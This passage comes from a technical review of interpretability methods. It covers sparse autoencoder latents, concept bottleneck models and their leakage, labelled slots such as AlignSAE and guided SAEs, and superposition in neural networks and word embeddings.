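One percentage point of 50 recommendations is half a product per user. Both changes are in the expected direction, and turning the latents down reduced recommendations of bras and lingerie in particular. Alfasi and colleagues say this confirms that the latents form a controllable gender axis. A shift this small needs a control, such as changing six unrelated latents by the same amounts. Alfasi and colleagues also trained the SAE on products but changed the latents for users, which may have weakened the effect.

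Arviv and colleagues increased one latent in Bob Dylan's vector, which moved him into the top 30 recommendations for listeners who preferred metal, contemporary pop or electronic music. This shows that the latent influences the recommender, but its effect is broader than a single genre, since it raised his ranking among fans of three very different styles.

### What each score can establish

| Score | Coherence | Recall | Correct name | Causal effect |
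|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word intrusion | yes, for the top words | no | no | no |
| Purity of the top items | yes, if well above the base rate | no | partly, since a name that is too broad can pass | no |
| F1 against a tagged set | yes | yes | yes, for concepts on the list | no |
| MonoSemanticity score | yes, as the chosen network measures similarity | no | no | no |
| Tversky score | partly, since it rewards a regular context | no | no | no |
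| Description tested on new texts | yes | partly, if the texts include medium and low activity | yes, if the judge is reliable | no |
| Changing the latent | no | no | partly, with a control | yes |

Neither recommender study reports recall or tests its latents' names on items with medium or low values, so the names are best read as descriptions of the items at the top of each latent's list. To justify calling a latent "horror", Arviv and colleagues would also need to show that it is active on most horror films and few others.

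## Does a factor trained on a label carry that concept and nothing else?

Researchers can choose names for latents before training rather than after, and train one dimension to match each name. We call these dimensions slots. The other dimensions are free, meaning training can use them for anything the labels leave out, much as PLIER allows some of its factors to have no pathway.

A factor trained on a label can predict that label accurately and still carry information about other things, which researchers call leakage. Leakage matters to anyone who relies on a factor's name to explain or change a model's output.

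### Concept bottleneck models

Researchers were training factors on labels before the current interest in SAEs. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an idea that researchers had used in 2009 to recognise faces and animals. The model first predicts a set of named concepts from an image, then makes its final prediction from those concepts alone.

Koh and colleagues take an ordinary neural network, resize one layer so that it has one neuron per concept, and add a penalty for errors in predicting the concepts. One of their models scores ten clinical concepts in knee X-rays, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and uses the scores to grade the severity of arthritis. Another scores 112 attributes of a bird, such as wing colour and beak shape, and uses them to choose among 200 species.

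This design has no free dimensions, so the final step gets information about the image only through the named scores. If the model scores an artefact as a bone spur, a radiologist can correct that score and get a new grade. Koh and colleagues point out that nobody could change one concept in isolation if the final step also used the image directly. Free dimensions can cause a similar problem, so correcting a slot works properly only if they don't also carry that slot's concept.

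Koh and colleagues trained their models in three ways:

- **Independent:** the final step learns from the true concept labels.
- **Sequential:** the model learns the concepts first, and the final step then learns from the model's own scores.
- **Joint:** both steps learn together, and training minimises the error on the final task plus λ times the error on the concepts.

On the birds, the jointly trained model chose the wrong species 19.9% of the time, compared with 24.0% for independent training and 24.3% for sequential training. Its average error on the concepts was similar, at 3.1% compared with 3.4% for the other two. Koh and colleagues note that joint training can modify the concepts to improve the final prediction, so the learned concepts may carry additional information.

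### How a score for wing colour can reveal the species

Suppose that the final step sees only one score, for black wings, and that four species are equally common. Here are two sets of scores that a model might give them:

| Species | Black wings? | Clean score | Leaky score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | yes | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Grackle | yes | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Swan | no | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Egret | no | 0.05 | 0.05 |

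If we count any score above 0.5 as "black wings", both sets of scores are right about every bird. With the clean scores, the final step can only narrow the species down to two and guess, so it is right half the time. With the leaky scores, it can identify every species by using cut-offs at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. True wing colour gives one bit of information about the species, so one of the two bits in the leaky score is leakage.

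Joint training favours the leaky scores because they reduce the loss on species by far more than they increase the weighted loss on wings. Under the logistic loss, a score of p for a bird with black wings gives a loss of −ln p, which averages 0.05 for the clean scores and 0.11 for the leaky ones. Koh and colleagues set λ, the weight on the concept loss, to 0.01 for the birds, which would reduce this difference to less than 0.001. Guessing between two species gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, while identifying the right one gives a loss near zero.

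The leak also makes corrections unreliable. Suppose a grackle in bright sunlight gets a score of 0.40 for black wings, and a birdwatcher who can see that its wings are black changes the score to 1. The final step classifies any bird with a score above 0.9 as a crow, so the accurate correction makes the model misidentify the grackle.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines concepts-task leakage as information about the final task in the learned scores beyond what the true concepts contain. It also defines interconcept leakage, where a score contains extra information about other concepts. For example, the black-wing score might be 0.95 for birds with hooked beaks and 0.85 for birds with straight ones.

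### Measuring leakage

A score that predicts the final task better than the true value of its concept must contain something else. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested this on the knee X-rays by training models with one concept at a time. These were the ranges of the error in the arthritis grade across the ten concepts:

| Source of the prediction | Lowest error | Highest error |
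|---|---|---|
| True value of the concept | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Independent training | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Sequential training | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Joint training | 0.44 | 0.50 |

The joint models did almost equally well with any single concept, even one that carries little information about the grade. Joint training on all ten concepts together reached 0.42, so one supposedly narrow score carried nearly as much useful information as the full set. Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training may be the only way to get the promised benefits of concept bottleneck models.

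Sequential training can also leak, though it looks fairly safe in this table. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so the right answer to both was always no. A second network then classified the digits as odd or even using only the two scores. The true labels would have given 50% accuracy, but the scores gave 69%.

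The first network was never trained to distinguish odd from even, so its training did not reward encoding that difference. Its scores were still informative because they depended on how far each image was from the boundary between "four" and "not four". A nine may look more like a four than a zero does, and so get a higher score. Both scores correlated strongly with the main direction along which the images vary (−0.72 and −0.67), and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. Meaningless concepts, defined by random planes through the space of images, also leaked information, and the leakage increased with the number of concepts.

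Mahinpei and colleagues therefore warn that even if a model's score for "increased tremors" predicts Parkinson's disease well, we can't conclude that tremors themselves are strongly related to the disease in the data.

Rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes the gradations that carry the leaked information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial tasks whose concepts were uninformative by design. Soft scores gave high accuracy, and rounding them reduced accuracy to about 50%. Parisini and colleagues treat independently trained models with rounded concepts as free of leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are more cautious, because even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount about the handwritten digits. Each rounded score can hold at most one bit, so twenty scores can together hold up to twenty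 bits.

Another possible remedy is to remove correlations between the dimensions, as concept whitening does. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this method and could still predict each of three digit concepts from any of the learned concept dimensions. One reason is that uncorrelated dimensions can still depend on each other, like the coordinates of the rotated square in the ICA example.

Parisini and colleagues turned their two definitions into scores, and report that these strongly predict how much models benefit when people correct the concepts. They trace leakage to four main causes: too little weight on the concept labels, an incomplete list of concepts, a final step of the wrong form, and representations that can hold too much information. The last affects concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a vector instead of one number. These models are often as accurate as ordinary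 networks, but Parisini and colleagues found both kinds of leakage in them.

### AlignSAE

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, apply labelled slots to language models. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented biographies of 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They then kept GPT-2 fixed and trained an SAE on its activity at the end of questions about these six facts. The SAE had 10,000 free latents and six slots, one for each kind of fact. They trained it only to reconstruct GPT-2's activity for the first 100 passes through the data, then added the labels for the next 500.

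Three losses join the usual reconstruction and sparsity terms:

- **Binding:** the six slot values become probabilities that add up to 1, and the loss is −ln of the probability of the correct slot.
- **Decorrelation:** any correlation between a slot and a free latent adds to the loss, which discourages the free latents from duplicating the slots.
- **Value:** a small network has to predict the first token of the answer (a word or part of one) from the value of the correct slot.

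If the correct slot has a value of 3 and the other five are 0, the correct slot's probability is e³/(e³ + 5) = 0.80 and the binding loss is 0.22. If all six are equal, the loss is 1.79. Adding the same amount to every slot does not change the loss, so it depends only on the differences between slots and does not require a slot to be zero when its concept is absent.

The value loss works against purity. The label "university" means a question asks about someone's university, but the value loss rewards the slot for also encoding which university it is. Yang and colleagues count this as an advantage because it makes the slots informative about the answer. If the concept is the kind of question, it is also deliberate leakage. However, the slots don't seem to have stored much of the answer, since a reported value loss of about 3.4 corresponds to a typical probability of only 3% for the correct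 first token.

The binding worked well in the middle of the network. At layer 6, the correct slot had the highest value for every test question with familiar wording and for 91% of those with new wording, such as "alma mater" in place of "go to college". At layer 0, it had the highest value for 24% of the questions with familiar wording, not far above the 17% expected from guessing.

### Swapping one concept for another

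Yang and colleagues also tested whether the slots control GPT-2's answers. They asked GPT-2 about one fact while adding another slot's direction to its activity, and counted a swap as successful only if GPT-2 correctly answered the question matching the added slot. In one case, GPT-2 first answered a question about a birth date with "24, March, 1964", then with Wesleyan University after they added twice the direction of the university slot.

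Their abstract gives a success rate of 94.8% for these swaps, but their detailed results give 84.7%. The error breakdown lists 154 failures in 1,000 examples, which fits the lower figure. Success depended heavily on the strength of the change, with rates of 54% at a strength of 1, 85% at 2 and 23% at 10.

About three-quarters of the 154 failures still produced the right kind of answer. For example, at the higher strength of 10, a swap from university to major produced "Geography" for someone who had studied physical therapy. So a slot can select the kind of fact without retrieving the correct fact about the person.

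Removing each loss in turn gave these results, with every version tested at its own best strength:

| Version | Correct slot highest, new wordings | Successful swaps | Best strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three losses | 0.912 | 0.847 | 2 |
| No binding | 0.167 | 0.053 | 0.1 |
| No decorrelation | 0.689 | 0.046 | 10 |
| No value loss | 0.172 | 0.720 | 100 |

Without decorrelation, the correct slot was still highest in most cases, but swaps almost never worked. Yang and colleagues infer that the concepts had leaked into the free latents, a problem Koh and colleagues had warned about. The bottom row is harder to explain. The correct slot was highest no more often than chance, even though the binding loss was still in use, but swaps worked at a very high strength. A swap uses only the slot's direction in the decoder, so it can have the right effect even when the encoder does not activate the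 slot on the right questions.

The opposite happened in a harder task with 20 relations and two steps, such as naming the classmate of someone's mentor. The correct slot was highest at both steps every time, but at most 7.86% of swaps succeeded, compared with up to 2.7% for an ordinary SAE. Yang and colleagues attribute the low rate to how GPT-2 computes the second step, which uses many earlier positions in the text, while a swap changes only one. Even perfect binding therefore gives little assurance that a swap will change the model's answer as intended.

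They also tried 91 relations from Freebase, a large database of facts. The correct slot was highest for 98.7% of training questions and 75.7% of new ones. Guessing would give about 1%. Two relations with only four and six examples did noticeably worse. Chen and Veloso had a more severe version of this problem with "cardiology".

### What a perfect binding leaves open

To measure how exclusively a slot represents its concept, Yang and colleagues use the mutual information gap. For each concept k, they find the two slots whose values are most informative about it and calculate

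MIG<sub>k</sub> = (I<sub>1</sub> − I<sub>2</sub>) / H(k)

Here I<sub>1</sub> and I<sub>2</sub> are the amounts of information in the best and second-best slots, and H(k) is the total uncertainty about whether the concept applies. The average gap for the six facts was 0.173, compared with 0.000 for an ordinary SAE of the same size. For the 20 relations, it was 0.035, compared with 0.004 for the ordinary SAE.

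The ordinary SAE may still contain the concepts despite its gap of zero, since two latents that both followed "university" perfectly would also have a gap of zero. Yang and colleagues say they expected this result because nothing in ordinary training encourages one latent to hold a concept exclusively.

The gap of 0.173 is more surprising. It would be about 0.93 if the six kinds of question were equally common and each slot were on for its own kind and off for the rest. The correct slot is always the highest, but either a slot's own value often isn't enough to tell whether its concept applies, or another slot is nearly as informative about that concept. Checking only which slot is highest can hide both problems.

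Yang and colleagues add that the one-to-one mapping comes from the training objective and need not reflect how GPT-2 itself organises its knowledge. A slot labelled "birth date or employer" would probably also learn to be highest for questions about either, just as inverting the tag block gives the identity even with the wrong tags. The test with new wordings rules out slots that only memorise phrases, but it can't show that GPT-2 itself uses these six divisions.

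### The guided SAE and its score

*Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a guided SAE in which each slot has a value between 0 and 1 and is trained with a logistic loss against its own label. A slot should therefore be near 0 when its concept is absent, which AlignSAE's binding loss doesn't require. The guided SAE's loss also allows several concepts to be present at once, which suits labels that overlap.

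Härle and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on the language model Llama 3 8B. They used labels for 26 concepts: toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, such as names and telephone numbers. When a label covered a whole passage, they applied it to every token, so even "the" counted as toxic in a toxic passage. They expect such irrelevant tokens to average out over a large dataset.

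Their Feature Monosemanticity Score takes three measurements for a concept:

1. Train a decision tree to predict the label from the latents, and record the accuracy a<sub>0</sub> of the single best latent.
2. Remove that latent, train again and record the new best accuracy a<sub>1</sub>. The local score is 2(a<sub>0</sub> − a<sub>1</sub>).
3. Let the tree use more and more latents. The global score is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy over a<sub>0</sub>.

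The final score is a<sub>0</sub> × (local + global)/2. For toxicity, the guided SAE's best latent had an accuracy of 0.78, with a local score of 0.14 and a global score of 0.80, which gives 0.78 × 0.47 = 0.37. These are the final scores:

| Concept | Ordinary SAE | Guided SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Private information, average of 24 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
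| Average | 0.27 | 0.52 |

A set of latents with no information about a concept would score 0.25. Its best accuracy would be 0.5, removing a latent would change nothing, and adding others wouldn't help, so the score would be 0.5 × (0 + 1)/2. The ordinary SAE's best toxicity latent was right 69% of the time, well above chance, but the SAE's final score was 0.26, barely above the score for no information.

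The other results support the improvement more directly. For each of the 26 concepts, the best single latent was the slot that Härle and colleagues had assigned to it. The ordinary SAE needed 41 latents on average to match the assigned slot's accuracy, and more than 750 for some kinds of private information, such as usernames. Härle and colleagues suggest that results for toxicity improved least because it covers several things, including hate speech and profanity, that may need their own slots.

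The score measures whether a concept has one latent and no close substitutes. In the terms used for tag blocks, it tests whether the tag is monosemic, not whether the factor is monosemantic. A toxicity slot that was also slightly active on harmless text about crime could still score well if the test data contained few such texts. Härle and colleagues did observe slots responding weakly to concepts related to their own.

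The slots also changed Llama's output somewhat more effectively than ordinary latents. On a measure that averages the presence of the intended style and the quality of the language, the guided SAE scored 0.72 for Shakespearean writing and the ordinary SAE scored 0.64. For reducing toxicity, the scores were 0.98 and 0.95.

### Supervising locations, or fixing the values

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, a method for image models, supervise both a score for whether each concept appears and a map of where it appears. They train the concept part first and freeze it, then train free dimensions to reconstruct what it missed.

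A test of the maps used only concepts for parts of the face and compared how well the concept part reconstructed the face and the background. At one early layer, the error on the background was 1.47 times the error on the face, while the ratio for a concept embedding model was 1.02. This is evidence that the face concepts carry less information about the background. It doesn't show that "beard" and "eyes" are separate from each other, since both are within the face.

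In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) remove the encoder. They give each concept, such as "blond hair", a block of ten dimensions, which is zero when the concept is absent from a description and has the same learned values whenever it is present. The wing-colour leak can't occur here because a block has no intermediate values. Leakage can still enter through the decoder, which may associate a concept's block with other concepts that often appear with it.

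El Harzli and colleagues trained this model on about 1,500 descriptions for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. They then changed brown hair to blond in scenes, although no training description had combined blond hair with blue eyes. They inspected more than 50 images. The hair colour changed correctly in all of them, but the edits sometimes altered other parts of the picture.

### Concepts that nearly always occur together

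Some failures come from the data, so adding another loss can't fix them. Suppose that 1,000 photographs of birds have these labels:

| | Black beak | Other beak |
|---|---|---|
| Black wings | 500 | 5 |
| Other wings | 5 | 490 |

A slot that detected only black beaks would agree with the label "black wings" on 990 photographs and disagree on ten, so it would pass most tests of accuracy. If beaks are easier to detect than wings, training may well produce such a slot. Without those ten photographs, the labels could not separate wings from beaks, just as Labeled LDA cannot separate two tags that always occur together.

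A penalty on correlations between slots would make this worse. The two labels have a correlation of 0.98, so accurate slots must be correlated too, and pushing their correlation to zero would make at least one of them inaccurate.

The bird dataset is prone to this problem because Koh and colleagues assigned the attributes by species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label, whatever its photograph showed. Any feature that identifies a crow then predicts the label just as well as its wings do. Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which pixels affected the "wing pattern" slot and found that the whole bird mattered, even with independent training. They caution that such maps may be poorly suited to these models. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) reports a similar result for chest X-rays with labels assigned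 by class, where the model used the same parts of the image to predict every concept.

AlignSAE's tests don't include overlapping concepts, because each question is about one fact and no two labels ever apply at the same step. Its high binding accuracy therefore doesn't show how it would handle them. Separating overlapping concepts requires examples in which they occur apart, such as black-winged birds with yellow beaks, and labels that describe each photograph individually.

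### Concepts missing from the list

Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the model's concepts covers that. Training may then store signs of spread in the score for the grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would unknowingly also change the model's information about the spread.

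Mahinpei and colleagues tested this by training a model to predict whether at least two of three independently generated numbers were positive, with labels for only the first two. Those two numbers determine the answer when they have the same sign, but when their signs differ, as they do half the time, the answer depends entirely on the third number. The best possible AUC from the two true labels is therefore 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its two slots also carried information about the third number. Each slot predicted that number's sign with an AUC of about 0.75.

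Adding a free dimension did not solve the problem. It did not reliably capture the missing concept, which it predicted with an average AUC of 0.4 and a spread of 0.4 between runs. Sometimes it also contained information about the two labelled concepts. Training does not constrain which dimension holds an unlabelled concept, so the concept can end up in any dimension with spare capacity.

An SAE has no final task to encourage it to store extra information in a concept's slot, but having to reconstruct its input can have the same effect. In the detailed version of AlignSAE's objective, the sparsity penalty applies only to the free latents, so storing the information in a slot instead can reduce the penalty. The decorrelation loss doesn't prevent this if the information is only in the slot, because no free latent then correlates with it.

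Rounding the slots would block most of the leak, but it would also make the final prediction less accurate, because the missing concept would no longer reach it. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using that loss of accuracy to check the concept list. If soft scores predict much better than rounded ones, the list probably lacks a relevant concept, and experts can look for one to add.

### The case for finding concepts instead

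A labelled slot requires someone to name the concept and collect examples, and once they have done that, other tools may work as well or better. This is partly why Peng and colleagues would rather use SAEs to find concepts nobody has listed. They cite an evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on an SAE's latents did not outperform classifiers trained directly on the language model's activity. This makes sense, because an SAE only approximates that activity and loses some of its information.

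They contrast this with studies whose goal was to find the concepts. In one, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on news headlines and picked the latents that best predicted how many readers engaged with each headline. The resulting hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from topic models or from prompting a language model, and people rated them as more helpful. In another, Lindsey and colleagues examined a language model as it wrote a rhyming couplet. A latent for "rabbit", a concept nobody would have known to train a slot for beforehand, was already active at the end of the first line. This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, and further experiments confirmed it.

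Leakage also does less harm in this kind of work. Once a latent has suggested that headlines about protests attract more readers, researchers can themselves label which headlines are about protests and check the claim without the latent. This check will reveal any impurity in the latent. Someone who uses a slot to detect toxicity or change an answer has no such check, so any impurity affects the result directly.

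The results for AlignSAE support only part of this argument. In the two-step task, a linear classifier identified the relation almost perfectly, so slots aren't needed just for detection. Swaps worked better with AlignSAE's slots than with the classifier's directions, though they seldom worked with either. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may be useful for known concepts too, and the two approaches can be combined. Researchers could search the free latents for concepts missing from the list, collect labels for the useful ones, and give each one its own slot.

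## What if there are more concepts than dimensions?

Giving every concept its own factor requires at least as many factors as concepts. For tags, this limit follows from the rank of the tag block, which is the largest number of its columns we can choose so that none is a weighted sum of the others. Rank never exceeds the number of rows, and a tag block with k factors has k rows, so its rank is at most k. The identity matrix for n tags has rank n, so the perfectly monosemic model that Chen and Veloso define is impossible with fewer factors than tags. With 100 factors for the 857 Kaggle tags, at least 757 tags would have no factor to themselves.

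Suppose we have two factors and three films, one with only the tag "horror", one with only "romance" and one with only "war". A factorisation has to drop a tag, merge two tags or let all three overlap. The table shows the rebuilt tags for each film, in the order horror, romance, war:

| | Horror film | Romance film | War film | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop "war" | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
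| Merge "romance" and "war" | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| Overlap all three | 0.67, −0.33, −0.33 | −0.33, 0.67, −0.33 | −0.33, −0.33, 0.67 | 1 |

No pair of factors can bring the error below 1, so an ordinary factorisation has no reason to prefer any of these solutions.

### Three directions in a plane

The overlapping solution gets every number slightly wrong, but its false entries are all negative. If a tag can't have a negative strength, we can set those entries to zero. Neural networks often replace negative numbers with zero using a function called ReLU. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that adding ReLU can lead networks to store more concepts than they have dimensions.

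Their networks compress a list x of concept strengths into a shorter list, Wx, and then rebuild it:

x̂ = ReLU(W'Wx + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one concept, and b is a list of learned constants. Here are three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

| W | horror | romance | war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Dimension 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

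To read a concept from the compressed list, we multiply the list by the concept's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and add the products. If only horror is present, the list is (1, 0), which gives a reading of 1 for horror and −0.5 for each of the others. The unwanted readings are called interference. ReLU removes them in this case, but not when several concepts are present:

| Concepts present | Readings | After ReLU |
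|---|---|---|
| Horror | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Horror and romance | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Superposition is therefore cheap if the concepts are rare. Suppose that each concept is present at a strength of 1 in a share p of films, independently of the others. Instead of overlapping all three, we could give two concepts a dimension each and always guess the average, p, for the third. These are the average squared errors:

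| p | Overlap all three | Drop one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |
| 0.10 | 0.017 | 0.090 |
| 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

Dropping a concept causes a large error in every film where it is present, whereas overlapping concepts cause an error only when at least two of them are present in the same film. This almost never happens if each concept is present in 1% of films.

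Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks to store five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all the concepts were always active, the networks stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, they stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five in a pentagon.

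They also measured how much of a dimension each concept gets:

D<sub>i</sub> = ‖W<sub>i</sub>‖² / Σ<sub>j</sub> (Ŵ<sub>i</sub>·W<sub>j</sub>)²

Here W<sub>i</sub> is the direction for concept i, and Ŵ<sub>i</sub> is the same direction scaled to length 1. Each concept in the triangle gets 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3 of a dimension. A concept in an opposite pair gets 1/2, and one in a pentagon gets 2/5. In networks with 400 equally important concepts and 30 dimensions, the average share stayed close to 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity, because most concepts were in opposite pairs.

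The number of nearly perpendicular directions that a space can hold grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

Both dimensions of the plane are mixtures of concepts, and no rotation can give three concepts a dimension each when there are only two. But each concept still has its own direction, and an SAE can give each direction its own latent because it can have more latents than there are dimensions.

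A concept can also have its own combination of factors. Zhang and colleagues show that if each concept uses a different combination of at most c neurons out of d, the number of concepts is at most

C(d, 1) + C(d, 2) + … + C(d, c)

where C(d, j) is the number of ways to choose j neurons from d. By this count, 18 factors are enough to give each of the 857 Kaggle tags a different combination of up to three. This avoids the rank limit because "all three factors are active" is not a weighted sum. But the name then belongs to the combination, and the individual factors can still be polysemantic. Zhang and colleagues add that having enough combinations doesn't guarantee that they are active on different inputs.

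### Three causes of a mixed dimension

A dimension can be a mixture even when there is room for every concept, so a mixture alone is not evidence of superposition. It can have at least three causes, with different remedies:

| Cause | Example | What can separate the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Too few dimensions | three genres in a plane | more dimensions, or a longer list of latents |
| Arbitrary basis | "account" minus "transaction" | a different mixing matrix M |
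| Concepts that occur together | black wings and black beaks | data in which they occur apart |

Elhage and colleagues say that a layer has a privileged basis if something about the network makes its individual dimensions special. Word embeddings don't have one, because any invertible matrix M can mix their dimensions without changing the fit. ReLU removes this freedom because it acts on each neuron separately. That encourages concepts to line up with neurons, although superposition can still prevent it.

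Concepts that occur together tend to merge when space is short. If a network has room for only one of two correlated concepts, a and b, it stores (a + b)/√2 and discards (a − b)/√2. Elhage and colleagues tested this with three pairs of concepts in two dimensions. The concepts in a pair were always active together, but their strengths were unrelated. When each pair was active at most 5% of the time, all six concepts had separate directions, with partners side by side in a hexagon. As the pairs became more frequent, the two concepts within each pair merged, one pair after another, until all three pairs had merged when each was active about a quarter of the time. In networks with more room, correlated concepts were at right angles.

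Training can also leave concepts mixed unnecessarily. Jermyn and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 neurons at several learning rates, which set the size of each training step. The networks all reached the same error, but those with higher learning rates had many more monosemantic neurons. Starting each neuron's bias, the constant added to its input, at about −1 made the networks highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried. This stopped working when concepts became so frequent that a typical 64-dimensional input contained more than 64 of them.

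### When interference helps

Interference between related concepts can make the readings more accurate. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) showed this in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, using a table much like those used in topic models. Each row was a passage of Wikipedia text, and each of the 10,000 columns showed whether a common word occurred in it. They compressed each row to fewer numbers, for example 200 or 800, by training networks of the kind Elhage and colleagues had used.

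The months formed a circle because January occurs more often with December and February than with August. "Christmas" pointed in a similar direction to the months it usually occurs with. When a passage contains both "December" and "Christmas", interference from "December" correctly raises the reading for "Christmas". When a passage mentions every month but not Christmas, the months' contributions to that reading almost cancel.

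"Beatles" is a more extreme case. When it was the only word in a row, the network barely rebuilt it. In 81% of the test passages that contained it, the surrounding words improved the result. A negative constant and ReLU suppressed most false readings when similar words appeared without "Beatles". If we named this direction "Beatles", the name would fit ordinary passages well, but testing the word alone would show that the reading depends largely on other words.

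Prieto and colleagues explain why training favours this arrangement. If a network stores n concepts separately at full length, its squared weights add up to about n. If it keeps only the m main directions along which the data vary, they add up to m. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, therefore favours the shared directions. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay brought them back.

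Principal component analysis, one of the oldest forms of factorisation, keeps the main directions of variation. Prieto and colleagues argue that this is itself a kind of superposition, in which correlated concepts share directions and no ReLU is needed. Both this kind and the kind that needs ReLU appeared in one of their networks with 800 dimensions. A weighted sum was enough to recover the 522 most frequent words, but 4,073 others needed ReLU.

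### The senses of a word

Word embeddings also have far more words than dimensions. Levy and Goldberg trained vectors of up to 1,000 numbers for 189,533 words, so even the longest vectors had only one dimension for about every 190 words. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) derives their factorisation of the co-occurrence table without assuming very long vectors.

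A single word can also combine several concepts. "Tie" can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something, but it has only one vector. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, found that this vector is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for the separate senses:

v<sub>tie</sub> ≈ α<sub>1</sub>v<sub>tie1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub>v<sub>tie2</sub> + α<sub>3</sub>v<sub>tie3</sub> + …

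The sense vectors are those we would get by labelling every "tie" in the text with its sense and training a vector for each label. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern idea of superposition to early research on embeddings, including work by Arora and colleagues.

They derive the sum from a simple model of text. Each short passage has a topic vector, and words whose vectors point in a similar direction are more likely to appear in it. Under this model, we can get a word's vector by averaging the vectors of the words around it and applying a linear transformation shared by all words. If 70% of the uses of "tie" are about clothing and 30% about sport, the average weights clothing contexts by 0.7 and sports contexts by 0.3. A linear transformation preserves weighted sums, so the word's vector has the same weights.

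To test the prediction, Arora and colleagues created words with two known senses by picking random pairs of words and replacing both words in each pair with one invented word throughout the text. With 1,000 pairs, the trained GloVe vectors for the invented words had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the predicted vectors. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the average was still 0.77.

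They also tested real words by computing a vector for each sense from its definition and examples in WordNet, an electronic dictionary. The words' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.76 to the nearest weighted sum of their sense vectors. For random vectors with 300 dimensions and three senses, the similarity would be about 0.1. Comparing each word with the senses of a different word would be fairer, because real word vectors are not random.

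The equation for "tie" can't recover the senses by itself, because infinitely many sets of vectors add up to the same total. Arora and colleagues therefore broke down all the words at once, using sparse coding, a close relative of the SAE. They looked for about 2,000 directions, called atoms, such that each word's vector was close to a weighted sum of at most five. "Tie" can then share an atom with "trousers", which helps to pin down its clothing sense. These were the five atoms for "tie":

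| Words closest to the atom | Likely sense |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | clothing |
| season, teams, winning | sports competition |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | drawn match |
| wires, cables, wiring | fastening or cable |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo | probably a mistake |

Arora and colleagues report that the last one or two atoms for a word are often wrong. They also discarded about 100 atoms that seemed meaningless. The word "tie" is 5-semic in the terms used for tags, but the clothing atom may still be monosemantic.

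In another test, a program received a word and 20 lists of eight related words. Each list described one sense, and the program had to find the senses that belonged to the word. The word "bat", for example, matched one list about flying at night and another about cricket. When the program chose four lists for each word, 65% of its choices were right, and it found 75% of the true senses. It did about as well as graduate students who were non-native English speakers. The program used the words' own vectors as well as the atoms, because 2,000 atoms are too few to distinguish all the senses in a dictionary.

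### The cost of pure latents

Sparse coding and SAEs provide more directions than dimensions, but only a few can be active at once. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, analyse what this limit costs if every latent has to stand for one concept. They measure the polysemanticity of m latents as

P = (1/m) Σ<sub>i</sub> (1 − max<sub>j</sub> cos²(d<sub>i</sub>, v<sub>j</sub>))

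where d<sub>i</sub> is the direction of latent i and v<sub>j</sub> is the true direction of concept j. A latent that points along one concept contributes 0. An equal mixture of two concepts at right angles has a squared cosine of 0.5 with each, so it contributes 0.5. "Account" minus "transaction" would also contribute 0.5, because squaring removes the sign. Five latents that all pointed along "horror" would contribute 0, so P measures whether latents are monosemantic, not whether each concept has only one latent.

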